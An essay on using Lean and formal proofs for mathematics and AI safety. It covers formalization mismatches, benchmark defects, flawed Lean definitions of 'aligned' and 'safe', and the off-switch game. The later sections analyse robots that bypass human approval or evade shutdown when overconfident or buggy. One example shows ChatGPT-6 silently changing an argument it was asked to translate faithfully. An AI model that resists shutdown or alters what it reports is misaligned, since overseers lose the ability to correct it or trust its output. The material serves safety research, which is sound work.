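Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared parts of the paper with the Lean code. Their main example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). Let N be the operation that takes a function's rate of change in a certain fixed direction. The lemma is about the reverse operation, which starts from a function F with average 0 and recovers the function N⁻¹F whose rate of change is F. It limits how large the derivatives of N⁻¹F can be, given the derivatives of F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are:

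- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The paper's version is stronger, since it needs information about fewer derivatives of F. Its proof breaks F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers.

1. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the size of wave k shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Reversing N divides each wave by a number that may be small, which costs at most one factor of |k|.
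3. Taking m derivatives of the result costs another m factors.
4. This leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions the sum over all waves is finite whenever the exponent is above 2, so the bound holds.

The Lean proof uses a sum with exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs one more derivative and does not certify the lemma in the paper. The paper's lemma still looks right, because m + 4 − 1 − m = 3, which is enough. The weaker Lean version does not affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof derives the theorem from it.

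A second mismatch is harder to dismiss. The paper bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure in terms of one quantity, while the bound in the closest Lean result also depends on a second quantity and has a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the paper's inequality relating the two quantities isn't enough to derive the paper's bound from the Lean bound.

They also show how easily a translation can repair a bad proof. They gave ChatGPT-6 an incorrect argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT-6 returned a Lean proof that compiled, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the incorrect ones in the argument it was supposed to translate.

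Bastounis and colleagues concede that OpenAI's Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. This limits their criticism, because a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the extra derivative. The written argument still needs ordinary peer review, since it has to be right for anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work or learn from the paper why solutions blow up. In making their concession, Bastounis and colleagues also assume that the main theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, which comparing lemmas cannot show. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* counts that comparison as part of the independent review of the result.

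Their paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This worst-case result implies little about typical papers. When Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT-6 that they were concerned about Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

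### What the Yang–Mills committee had to read

In OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, the main statement itself did not fully capture what was meant. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and existence means that it is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by David Gross, reviewed the Lean proof before its release. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement dated 3 November 2026, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formalization agreed with the informal treatment.

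They had an answer by 25 November. The proof was valid, but Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

The construction was right, even though the original theorem did not show that it was. Finding the gap required people who knew what Yang–Mills theory is supposed to be.

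### Defects in Lean benchmarks

Famous theorems get unusual scrutiny. Ammanamanchi and colleagues studied more ordinary material by running automatic checkers over five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. The collections contain about 10,000 problems across all 13 released versions, and the checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as about 1,500 possible divisions by zero, and many of those may be harmless. The checkers certified a definite fault for 398 of the findings.

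Half of the 398 are axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. The other 199 amount to about one for every 50 problems. This is not an error rate, since several versions repeat the same problems and the checkers can't detect a statement that is well formed but means the wrong thing. The audit also describes faults of that kind:

| Defect | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing part | The original asks for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean statement has only the inequality. | The problem is easier than intended |
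| Undefined symbol | The original sets u = y − 2x. The Lean statement lets u be any whole number. | The statement makes a different claim |
| Contradictory hypotheses | A sequence must not repeat with any period shorter than N, but every sequence counts as repeating with period 0. | The theorem is vacuous |
| Error in the source | The original swaps two variables in the solution of an equation. | A faithful translation is false |
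| Axiom in the problem file | The file assumes a fact instead of asking for a proof of it. | A solver may be able to cite the axiom |

These faults distort test scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems with certified faults that made them impossible, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered success rates. A score can therefore look reasonable because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

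### Checking a translation

The easiest check is to ask a language model whether the formal and informal statements agree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems whose faults were already known. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so it could reduce the number of statements that a person has to read but not replace the person. It was much better at detecting a missing condition or a wrong definition than a mistranslated premise or conclusion. Newer models may well do better, as GPT-5.2 is about a year old.

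Back-translation checks a formal statement in two steps. In the version that Khaitan and colleagues used, one model translated each Lean statement into literal English, with instructions to keep any errors instead of repairing them. A second model, the judge, then compared the English with the source and listed the differences. The judge caught two real defects in an earlier draft. One was a missing change of scale that would have made a hypothesis vacuous, and the other was a missing part of a conclusion. The judge rated all 13 final versions faithful.

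The 13 passes don't establish the judge's error rate, because nobody had an independent list of the faults it should have found. They included the two counterexamples that exploited a missing condition. The judge was not necessarily wrong to pass these, since the condition was already missing from the English wording. Back-translation compares two texts, so it can't detect a mistake that both contain.

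Test lemmas, which are small theorems that should hold if a definition is right, can catch some mistakes of that kind. For the tank, one such lemma is that a level of 11 is not safe. This lemma is false under the flawed definition based on natural numbers, so trying to prove it would expose the problem. The Yang–Mills committee's stronger tests exposed problems in the same way on a much larger scale. The kernel checks the proof of each test, so the tests are reliable, but they find only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. None of these studies measured how many mistakes such tests miss.

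People still judge the other methods against expert reading, which has a good record for simple statements. Adamczewski reports that a human reviewed all 44 of the integer-sequence conjectures that an earlier AI system had solved, and found no mistranslations. Even if the reviewer missed nothing, the underlying error rate could be as high as about 7%. The result is still encouraging, because mistranslated conjectures should be easier to solve and therefore more common among the solved ones. But conjectures about whole numbers are among the easiest to translate. Adamczewski did not check the full set of 492 and thinks some are probably mistranslated.

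Experts also make mistakes when they judge formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate a missing hypothesis with a linear algebra textbook exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space V is finite-dimensional. They say that the theorem needs this condition, but it holds without it, because every subspace of any vector space has a complement, a second subspace that shares only 0 with it and together with it generates the whole space. (The proof uses the axiom of choice, which Lean includes.) The Lean statement is more general than the exercise and still true.

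All these methods need something to compare the formal statement with. Number theorists agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem says, and the Yang–Mills committee could consult definitions that physicists and mathematicians had used for decades. Researchers who formalize "aligned" have no agreed definition, and some of their published conditions are misstated.

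## Formal definitions of "aligned" and "safe"

Jingyuan Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result about rational choice, in Lean. It then builds on the theorem to define an AI system with aligned preferences. The definition includes one condition labelled as deference to humans and another labelled as a safety constraint. Lean accepts both because they are well-formed, but neither means what its label suggests.

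### Preferences over lotteries

The theorem starts with a finite set of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a medical research AI could bring about a cure, a pandemic or no change. One lottery gives a 90% chance of a cure and a 10% chance of no change. A guaranteed cure is also a lottery, with probability 1 on the cure.

The agent's preferences are a relation between lotteries. In Lean, `pref p q` means that the agent considers p at least as good as q. If `pref q p` also holds, the agent is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers p.

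The textbook version of the theorem assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q, and some other gamble between them is worse than q.
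- Independence: if the agent mixes p and q with the same third lottery in the same proportions, its preference between them stays the same.

An agent that satisfies all four conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. There is a function u that gives each outcome a number, and `pref p q` holds exactly when the average of u under p is at least its average under q.

The proof constructs u from the preferences. It gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any other outcome x, there is exactly one probability α at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble with chance α of the best outcome and 1 − α of the worst. That α is the utility of x. If people are indifferent between no change and a gamble with a 99% chance of a cure and a 1% chance of a pandemic, then no change has a utility of 0.99. The choice of 0 and 1 is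 arbitrary, so any function au + b with a > 0 represents the same preferences.

The theorem is not in doubt, though it does not establish whether any AI system has preferences like these. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) gives a separate machine-checked proof in Isabelle. The faults in Li's alignment definitions do not affect the theorem, because no step of its proof uses them. EconPapers' *Details about Jingyuan Li*, last updated in February 2026, still lists Li's paper as a 2025 working paper and shows no correction.

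Li's formal version of the theorem has its own fault, in the continuity axiom. The textbook axiom applies only when q is strictly between p and r. Li's code requires p to be strictly better than r but allows q to be exactly as good as p. If q is p itself, the axiom requires some gamble between p and r to be strictly better than p. For example, if the agent prefers a cure to a pandemic, some gamble between the two must be better than a certain cure. But the independence axiom implies that every such gamble is worse.

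An agent with any strict preference therefore violates Li's axioms as printed, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies them, and for that agent the theorem is trivial. Li reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the printed check covers only independence. An attempt to prove continuity would have failed and exposed the mistake. The mistake is easy to fix by requiring q to be strictly worse than p and strictly better than r. The axioms then admit every agent that maximizes expected utility, and the alignment definitions can be judged separately from this mistake.

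### A safety constraint that every agent satisfies

In slightly shortened notation, Li's safety constraint reads:

```
∀ p x, catastrophic x → 0 < p x → ∃ q, pref q p
```

This means that if a lottery p gives any chance of a catastrophic outcome x, then there is a lottery q that the agent considers at least as good as p. Li's appendix instead describes q as some other lottery that the AI prefers to p, and concludes that the AI will avoid choices that risk catastrophe.

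The code does not require q to be different from p, and every lottery is at least as good as itself. (Apply completeness to p and p.) So q = p always works. Li's code already has a lemma for this, `PrefRel.refl`, which makes it possible to prove the safety constraint for any agent in one line:

```
fun p _ _ _ => ⟨p, PrefRel.refl p⟩
```

The constraint is vacuous. An AI that wants a pandemic more than anything else satisfies it.

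Requiring q to be strictly better than p would help only a little. For an agent with a utility function, the stricter constraint holds exactly when every catastrophic outcome has less than the highest utility. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 1 to a cure, 0.99 to a pandemic and 0 to no change. It satisfies the stricter constraint, yet it would rather cause a pandemic than leave the world alone. The constraint requires only that a better lottery exist among all possible lotteries, and the AI may be unable to bring that lottery about.

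A stricter constraint would make any lottery with a chance of catastrophe worse than every lottery without one. This is close to the guarantee in Li's explanation, but it conflicts with the continuity axiom. If the AI prefers a cure to no change and no change to a pandemic, continuity requires it to prefer some lottery between a cure and a pandemic to no change. The AI can obey an absolute ban on risking catastrophe only if it is indifferent between all the safe outcomes. Otherwise, someone has to decide how large a risk of a pandemic is acceptable for the chance of a cure and include that number in the definition.

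### A deference principle that runs backwards

The deference principle is supposed to make the AI respect clear human preferences. With `human` for the human preference relation, the code reads:

```
∀ p q, (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → pref p q
```

Li's appendix explains it differently. The AI should prefer p to q if, according to human preferences, p beats every lottery that q beats. This is sensible because p then does at least as well as q in every comparison. But the code swaps p and q inside the brackets, so the AI favors p when humans rate q at least as highly as p.

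Suppose human preferences are complete and transitive, and humans consider a cure (q) at least as good as a pandemic (p). If they consider the pandemic at least as good as some lottery r, then by transitivity they also consider the cure at least as good as r. The condition in brackets is therefore true, so the AI must consider the pandemic at least as good as the cure. The same reasoning works for any two lotteries, so whenever humans weakly prefer q to p, the AI must weakly prefer p to q.

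If human preferences also satisfy the other two axioms, humans have a utility function U. Suppose they are not indifferent to everything, and set U to 1 for their best outcome and 0 for their worst. The AI's utility function u then follows:

1. If humans are indifferent between two lotteries, each is at least as good as the other, so the AI must be indifferent between them too.
2. Humans are indifferent between an outcome x and a gamble with probability U(x) of the best outcome and 1 − U(x) of the worst. So is the AI, which means that u(x) = U(x) · u(best) + (1 − U(x)) · u(worst).
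3. Write b for u(worst) and a for u(worst) − u(best). The equation becomes u(x) = −aU(x) + b.
4. Humans prefer the best outcome to the worst, so the AI must consider the worst at least as good as the best. Therefore a is not negative.

If a is 0, the AI's utility is constant, so it is indifferent to what happens. If a is positive, the AI ranks all lotteries in exactly the opposite order to humans. For example, if a and b are both 1, a cure is worth 0 to the AI, no change 0.01 and a pandemic 1. This AI meets both of Li's conditions and so qualifies as having aligned preferences, while an AI that shares the human utility function does not.

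With p and q in the right order, the result becomes u = aU + b, where a is again at least 0. This admits an AI that shares human preferences and rules out one that reverses them, but it still admits an AI that cares about nothing. Trying to prove, as a test lemma, that an agent with the same utility function as humans satisfies the deference principle would have caught the mistake, because the lemma is false when p and q are swapped.

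The definition also places no conditions on human preferences. It takes the list of catastrophic outcomes as a fixed input, but it treats human preferences as a field that the person describing the AI fills in. Suppose that person sets `human p r` to mean that p and r are the same lottery. The condition in brackets then holds only when p and q are the same, and any lottery is as good as itself to every agent. Under this choice, any agent with a utility function counts as aligned, whatever that function is. For the definition to concern real people, someone has to fix their preferences before considering the AI's.

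### A contradictory axiom about reward learning

Developers often train a reward model on human comparisons, such as which of two answers a person prefers, and then train an AI system to score well on that model. Li represents the comparisons as a list of pairs of lotteries, with the preferred lottery first in each pair, and defines a reward model as a utility function and a preference relation. Li then declares as an axiom that the model's preferences are complete and transitive if three conditions hold.

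| Name of the condition | What Li's comments describe | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| `datasetCoverage` | The data cover enough of the space of preferences | The list has at least one pair |
| `consistentPreferences` | The preferences contain no cycles | No pair appears in both orders |
| `modelFitsData` | The model's preferences match the data | The model's relation holds for every pair |

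The conditions in the code are much weaker than their names suggest. A single comparison is enough to satisfy "coverage". A dataset in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A counts as consistent, although these preferences form a cycle.

The axiom is also contradictory, because of how the code defines a reward model. Li intends the preference relation to follow from the utility function, so that the model prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. But the code gives the relation only as a default value for a field, and in Lean anyone who constructs a reward model can replace a default. This allows the following argument:

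1. Choose two different lotteries, a and b, and let the dataset be the single pair (a, b).
2. Construct a reward model with any utility function, but replace the default relation with one that holds only from a to b.
3. The dataset is not empty, it does not contain (b, a), and the relation holds for its only pair. All three conditions are therefore true.
4. By the axiom, the relation is complete, so it must hold from a to a.
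5. The relation holds only from a to b, and a is not b. This is a contradiction.

Lean would therefore accept a proof of `False` from this axiom, and from `False` a proof of any other statement, including that a particular AI is aligned. Theorems that don't depend on the axiom are unaffected, and running `#print axioms` on a theorem would show whether it does.

Making the preference relation a fixed definition instead of a default would repair this by making the axiom unnecessary. Of any two expected utilities, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large" is transitive, so the model's preferences would be complete and transitive whatever its training data, even random noise. The proof would not use the three conditions, so the theorem would no longer be a result about learning.

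Li's main text says this part of the work provides machine-checked proofs that learned preference models satisfy the requirements of rationality. The appendix more accurately explains that the code assumes this claim as an axiom, without proof.

The name of another function in the same code, `vnm_utility_construction`, suggests that it computes an agent's utilities from its preferences. Instead, it returns 0 for every outcome, and a comment calls it a placeholder. A later example is supposed to use it to find the utilities of different stocks. Comments there list outputs of 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft, which the function could not have produced.

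### One theorem, two labels

Li's labels mislead because the definitions contain mistakes. A label can also mislead when the definition is exactly what its authors intended.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) all at once. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the 2026 conference version, prove the same main result with two of the three terms changed:

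| September 2025 | 2026 | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Accurate | The system makes no false claims: it answers each question correctly or abstains |
| Trusted | Trusted | People assume that the system is safe (2025) or accurate (2026) |
| AGI | Human-level reasoning | The system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution |

The definitions of "safe" and "accurate" are worded almost identically. The newer one adds that if a system makes random choices and has any chance of answering, its answer must be correct. The newer definition of trust also specifies whose trust is meant, so some people can trust a system that others do not.

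The simplest version of the proof concerns a system A that takes a program as input, always finishes, and outputs a verdict on whether the program always halts. Consider a program that runs A on its own code. If A's verdict is that the program always halts, the program runs forever. If A outputs any other verdict, the program halts.

An accurate A can't answer that the program always halts, because giving that answer would make it false. So A gives some other answer, and the program halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this argument and conclude that the program always halts, so they can solve a problem that A can't. This closely resembles Gödel's argument, with "A is accurate" in place of "the theory is consistent".

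The 2026 labels give a reading much closer to what the proof establishes than the 2025 labels do. They make the theorem appear to show that a system that never makes a mistake must leave some questions unanswered, including one about itself, whereas the 2025 labels make it appear to rule out safe AGI. Under the 2025 definition, a system that gave correct instructions for making a nerve agent would be safe, as would one that always replied "don't know", but one that misjudged a single harmless program would be unsafe.

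Panigrahy and Sharan were open about this. In the 2025 version, they warn that their definitions are strict, that safety can be interpreted in other ways, and that specifying safety objectives is a further difficulty. Still, the title could easily have misled a reader who did not read the definitions. The new label is an improvement. The 2026 version treats accuracy as related to safety only "in some situations".

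The 2026 version also adds a result that looks more directly relevant to safety. It calls a program harmless if the program never enters a set of harmful states chosen in advance. It shows that an accurate, trusted system for detecting harmful programs can't settle some cases that humans can, provided that the system always finishes and does not enter those states itself. This is a useful warning to anyone who hopes for a perfect detector, but the theorem doesn't restrict which states count as harmful, so the same proof would work if they were the states in which a program prints the letter q.

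### Specifying harm for guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI needs a definition of harm because its verifier checks an AI system's outputs against a safety specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a defense of the approach by one of the people who wrote the position paper on it. It proposes that the specification express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation. One advantage is that the public could inspect a specification, whereas companies often keep secret the standing instructions they give their chatbots.

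Even after people deliberate and agree on what they want, someone has to translate it into mathematics. A citizens' assembly might agree that an AI system must not endanger public health, but a verifier needs a condition on the variables in the world model, such as a limit on the number of infections. The translation can introduce errors, as happened with Li's deference principle, where a sensible English statement was coded backwards.

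A more basic objection is that a specification rules out only the harms written into it. `Safe` restricts only the level in the tank, so it permits a controller that prevents overflow by draining the tank into the room below.

Software raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A program that is supposed never to damage other people's computers might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a distant database. To rule this out, the specification and the world model would together have to describe that database in enough detail to deduce the damage. The difficulty is worse in biology, where a specification that a synthetic piece of DNA will not harm people would have to cover ways of causing harm that biologists have not yet discovered.

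*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guarantees can be useful even if, as critics say, notions like harm are too complex for certainty. A proof can put an upper limit on a probability, for example by showing that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. People who are unsure which specification is right can also use several and give each a weight.

These methods handle uncertainty about known harms well, but they help much less with harms that no specification lists. Suppose "the tank never overflows" and "the tank never overflows or runs dry" each get half the weight. If the chances of violating them are r₁ and r₂, the weighted risk is ½r₁ + ½r₂. A flood in the room below adds nothing to r₁ or r₂, and changing the weights would not fix this, because neither specification covers the room.

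Another safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model predicted and switches to a more cautious system if the two diverge. This can catch a mistake in the world model but may miss one in the specification, because a harm can occur exactly as the model predicted. When the controller drains the tank, the level falls as expected, so a monitor that tracks the level does not intervene.

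The most convincing part of the defense is its more modest argument that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and that guaranteed safe AI at least puts its assumptions in writing, where people can examine them. A plumber who read the tank's specification, for example, might well ask where the water goes, but couldn't if the requirement existed only in a developer's head. The defense also recommends combining guaranteed safe AI with existing safety methods, and does not present it as a solution to every AI risk.

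Engineers can reduce the problem further by listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. A rule that the tank may drain only into the sewer forbids draining it into the room below, even if nobody thought of the room. But such a list also forbids every harmless action that nobody thought to include, and a system with a very short list may be too restricted to be useful. This is acceptable for a railway signal or a pump, whose permitted actions are few and well understood. It is much harder to accept for an AI research assistant, because people want it partly for ideas that they could not have listed in advance.

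## Idealizations in alignment theorems

A safety theorem can have sensible definitions and consistent hypotheses and still apply to no real system, because it rests on an idealization, an assumption made in the knowledge that it is false. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into scientific theories. Physicists idealize when they ignore friction, and economists do when they assume that people are perfectly rational, usually because the real case is too complicated to analyze.

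The reference article *Idealization* (2008) points out that what is true in the ideal case may be false in reality. A reader therefore needs to know how much a theorem's conclusion depends on its idealizations. An idealization is harmless if a small departure from it changes the conclusion only slightly, and essential if a small departure can make the conclusion false. The tank theorem, in which a simple controller keeps a water level at or below 10, contains one of each.

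The harmless idealization is a perfect gauge. Suppose the gauge can be wrong by up to 0.5. When the level is 8.5, the gauge may read 8, so the controller adds 1 unit, the disturbance adds up to 1 more, and the level can reach 10.5. It can't go higher, because at any level above 8.5 the gauge reads more than 8 and the controller removes water. Lowering the controller's threshold from 8 to 7.5 makes the theorem true again, because the controller then adds water only when the true level is at most 8, and the next level is at most 10.

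The essential assumption is that the disturbance never exceeds 1 unit a minute, because the pump removes exactly that much. If steady rain adds 1.01 units a minute, a tank at 10 gains 0.01 a minute, or more than 14 units in a day. Lowering the threshold only delays the overflow, and preventing it requires a stronger pump.

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, sort idealizations by type and argue that each type has its own justification. Galilean idealization makes a problem tractable, and scientists hope to put the complications back later. Minimalist idealization keeps only the few factors that best explain what happens. The third type uses several models with different distortions. Many alignment theorems are minimalist because they isolate one incentive and leave out almost everything else about the AI system and the people around it.

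### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether a robot that is unsure of its goal would behave differently.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that has utility u for a human. The human knows u. The robot has only probabilities for it, but its aim is to maximize the human's utility. It has three options:

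- Act at once and bypass the human. This is worth E[u], the average of u over the robot's beliefs.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human permits it if u is positive and switches the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)].

For any u, max(u, 0) is at least u and at least 0. The same is true of the averages, so E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0), and waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to u being positive and some to u being negative.

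Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The extra 2 comes from the cases in which the human prevents a loss of 10. A robot that reasons this way keeps its off switch without any special instruction.

### When the human makes mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the human never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

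The simplest way to model human error is to suppose that the human decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the value of u. In the example, the human permits a good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e), and permits a bad one with probability e, which contributes −2e. Waiting is now worth 8 − 10e and acting is still worth 6, so the robot waits if e is below 0.2 and overrides the human if e is above 0.2. This threshold equals the chance that the robot does harm by acting because the possible gain and loss are the same size, so the decision goes to whichever of the robot and the human is less likely to be wrong.

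The general threshold takes three steps.

1. Waiting is worth (1 − e) · E[max(u, 0)] + e · E[min(u, 0)].
2. Since max(u, 0) − min(u, 0) = |u|, this equals E[max(u, 0)] − e · E|u|.
3. The best alternative to waiting is worth max(E[u], 0). Waiting is at least as good when e ≤ (E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)) / E|u|.

In the example, this gives (8 − 6) / 10 = 0.2. The formula is simpler if we write G for the expected gain from good outcomes and L for the expected loss from bad ones, as a positive number. Then E[u] = G − L and E|u| = G + L, and the threshold is min(G, L) / (G + L), which is never more than one half.

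| Robot's beliefs about u | Acting | Waiting, no mistakes | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (80%), −10 (20%) | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| +10 (99%), −10 (1%) | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| +10 (99%), −1,000 (1%) | −0.1 | 9.9 | About 0.497 |
| +10 (certain) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The perfectly rational human is therefore a harmless idealization for an uncertain robot and an essential one for a certain robot. In the last row, any chance of a mistake is enough to make the robot act on its own. A small chance of disaster has the opposite effect, as the third row shows, because even an unreliable human might prevent it. (If e exceeds the threshold in that row, the robot switches itself off instead of acting.)

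A robot becomes more certain as it learns what people want, so its tolerance for human error tends to fall. Designers could preserve that tolerance by keeping the robot artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

They also use a different model of error, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The human permits the action with probability p(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic human. With β = 5, the human is wrong about 45% of the time when u is 1 but only 12% of the time when u is 10. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

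σ² · E[p′(u)] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

Here p′(u) is the rate at which the human becomes more willing to permit the action as u rises, and a correction is any case where the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is unsure and the human's choices track u. The second term is the robot's expected loss if corrections were random. This model of error seems optimistic for advanced AI, since actions with very high stakes may also be the hardest for a supervisor to understand.

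Another idealization is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a related design obeys shutdown requests under certain conditions, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI system knows what the human has observed.

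Lean could check both the original theorem, which assumes that e is 0, and the version that allows for mistakes, which covers every e. Neither theorem gives the value of e for real people supervising a real AI system, so someone has to measure it.

### A robot with the wrong beliefs

The robot's prior, its beliefs before it sees any evidence, can also be wrong. Suppose the action is still harmful 20% of the time, but a programming mistake leaves the robot certain that u is +10. It values acting at 10 and waiting at 10 − 10e. If the human errs 1% of the time, the robot acts without waiting, which is actually worth 6 on average, while waiting is worth 7.9. Pressing the off switch can't correct the robot's belief, because it interprets every press as a mistake.

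*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a similar failure caused by a sign error. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. An unknown quantity θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a bug makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, so either 2 or 54.

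The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and the human loses 50. These losses reduce the average by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping.

Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem with only a trivial change to the example. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot updates correctly from a correct prior. But designers want an off switch mainly in case they have made a mistake elsewhere, and a sign error is a realistic mistake. For example, a sign error reversed Li's deference principle in a published Lean formalization.

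Programming the robot to obey shutdown instructions helps. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation where the human can shut it down, it does so, and the average is negative again.

Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify and which works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The module is a better target for a proof assistant than the robot's whole system of beliefs, because far fewer premises have to be true. It is only part of a solution, since the robot also needs a reason not to remove or evade the module. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but does not provide one.

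### Do trained models have utility functions?

The off-switch game, like the theorem that Li formalized, concerns agents with a utility function. Developers do not write a utility function into a language model, and training does not guarantee that the model will have one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the axioms of rational choice as restrictions to test rather than as consequences of a model's architecture.

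The best-known evidence that models come close is from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome x a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

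Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the implied values were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's choices implying that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States.

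A cycle rate below 1% is low, but the theorems require exactly 0. A set of 500 outcomes has about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles. These cycles matter little for predicting a typical choice, but they matter more if an adversary can look for them, because an agent with cyclic preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it where it started but with less money.

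In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that each choice had a consequence. More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 for questions based on Quora. The correlation was −0.60 after excluding models that had a strong tendency to pick whichever option came first or second. For a second set of tasks, taken from real occupations, it was only −0.25 after the same exclusion, too weak to distinguish from chance.

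Models' sensitivity to the order of the options is a serious problem for studies that average over that order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven moral principles, and each model judged 12 sets of them. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles agreed with the model's more likely answer to every question. Only 8 sets passed when the model had to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

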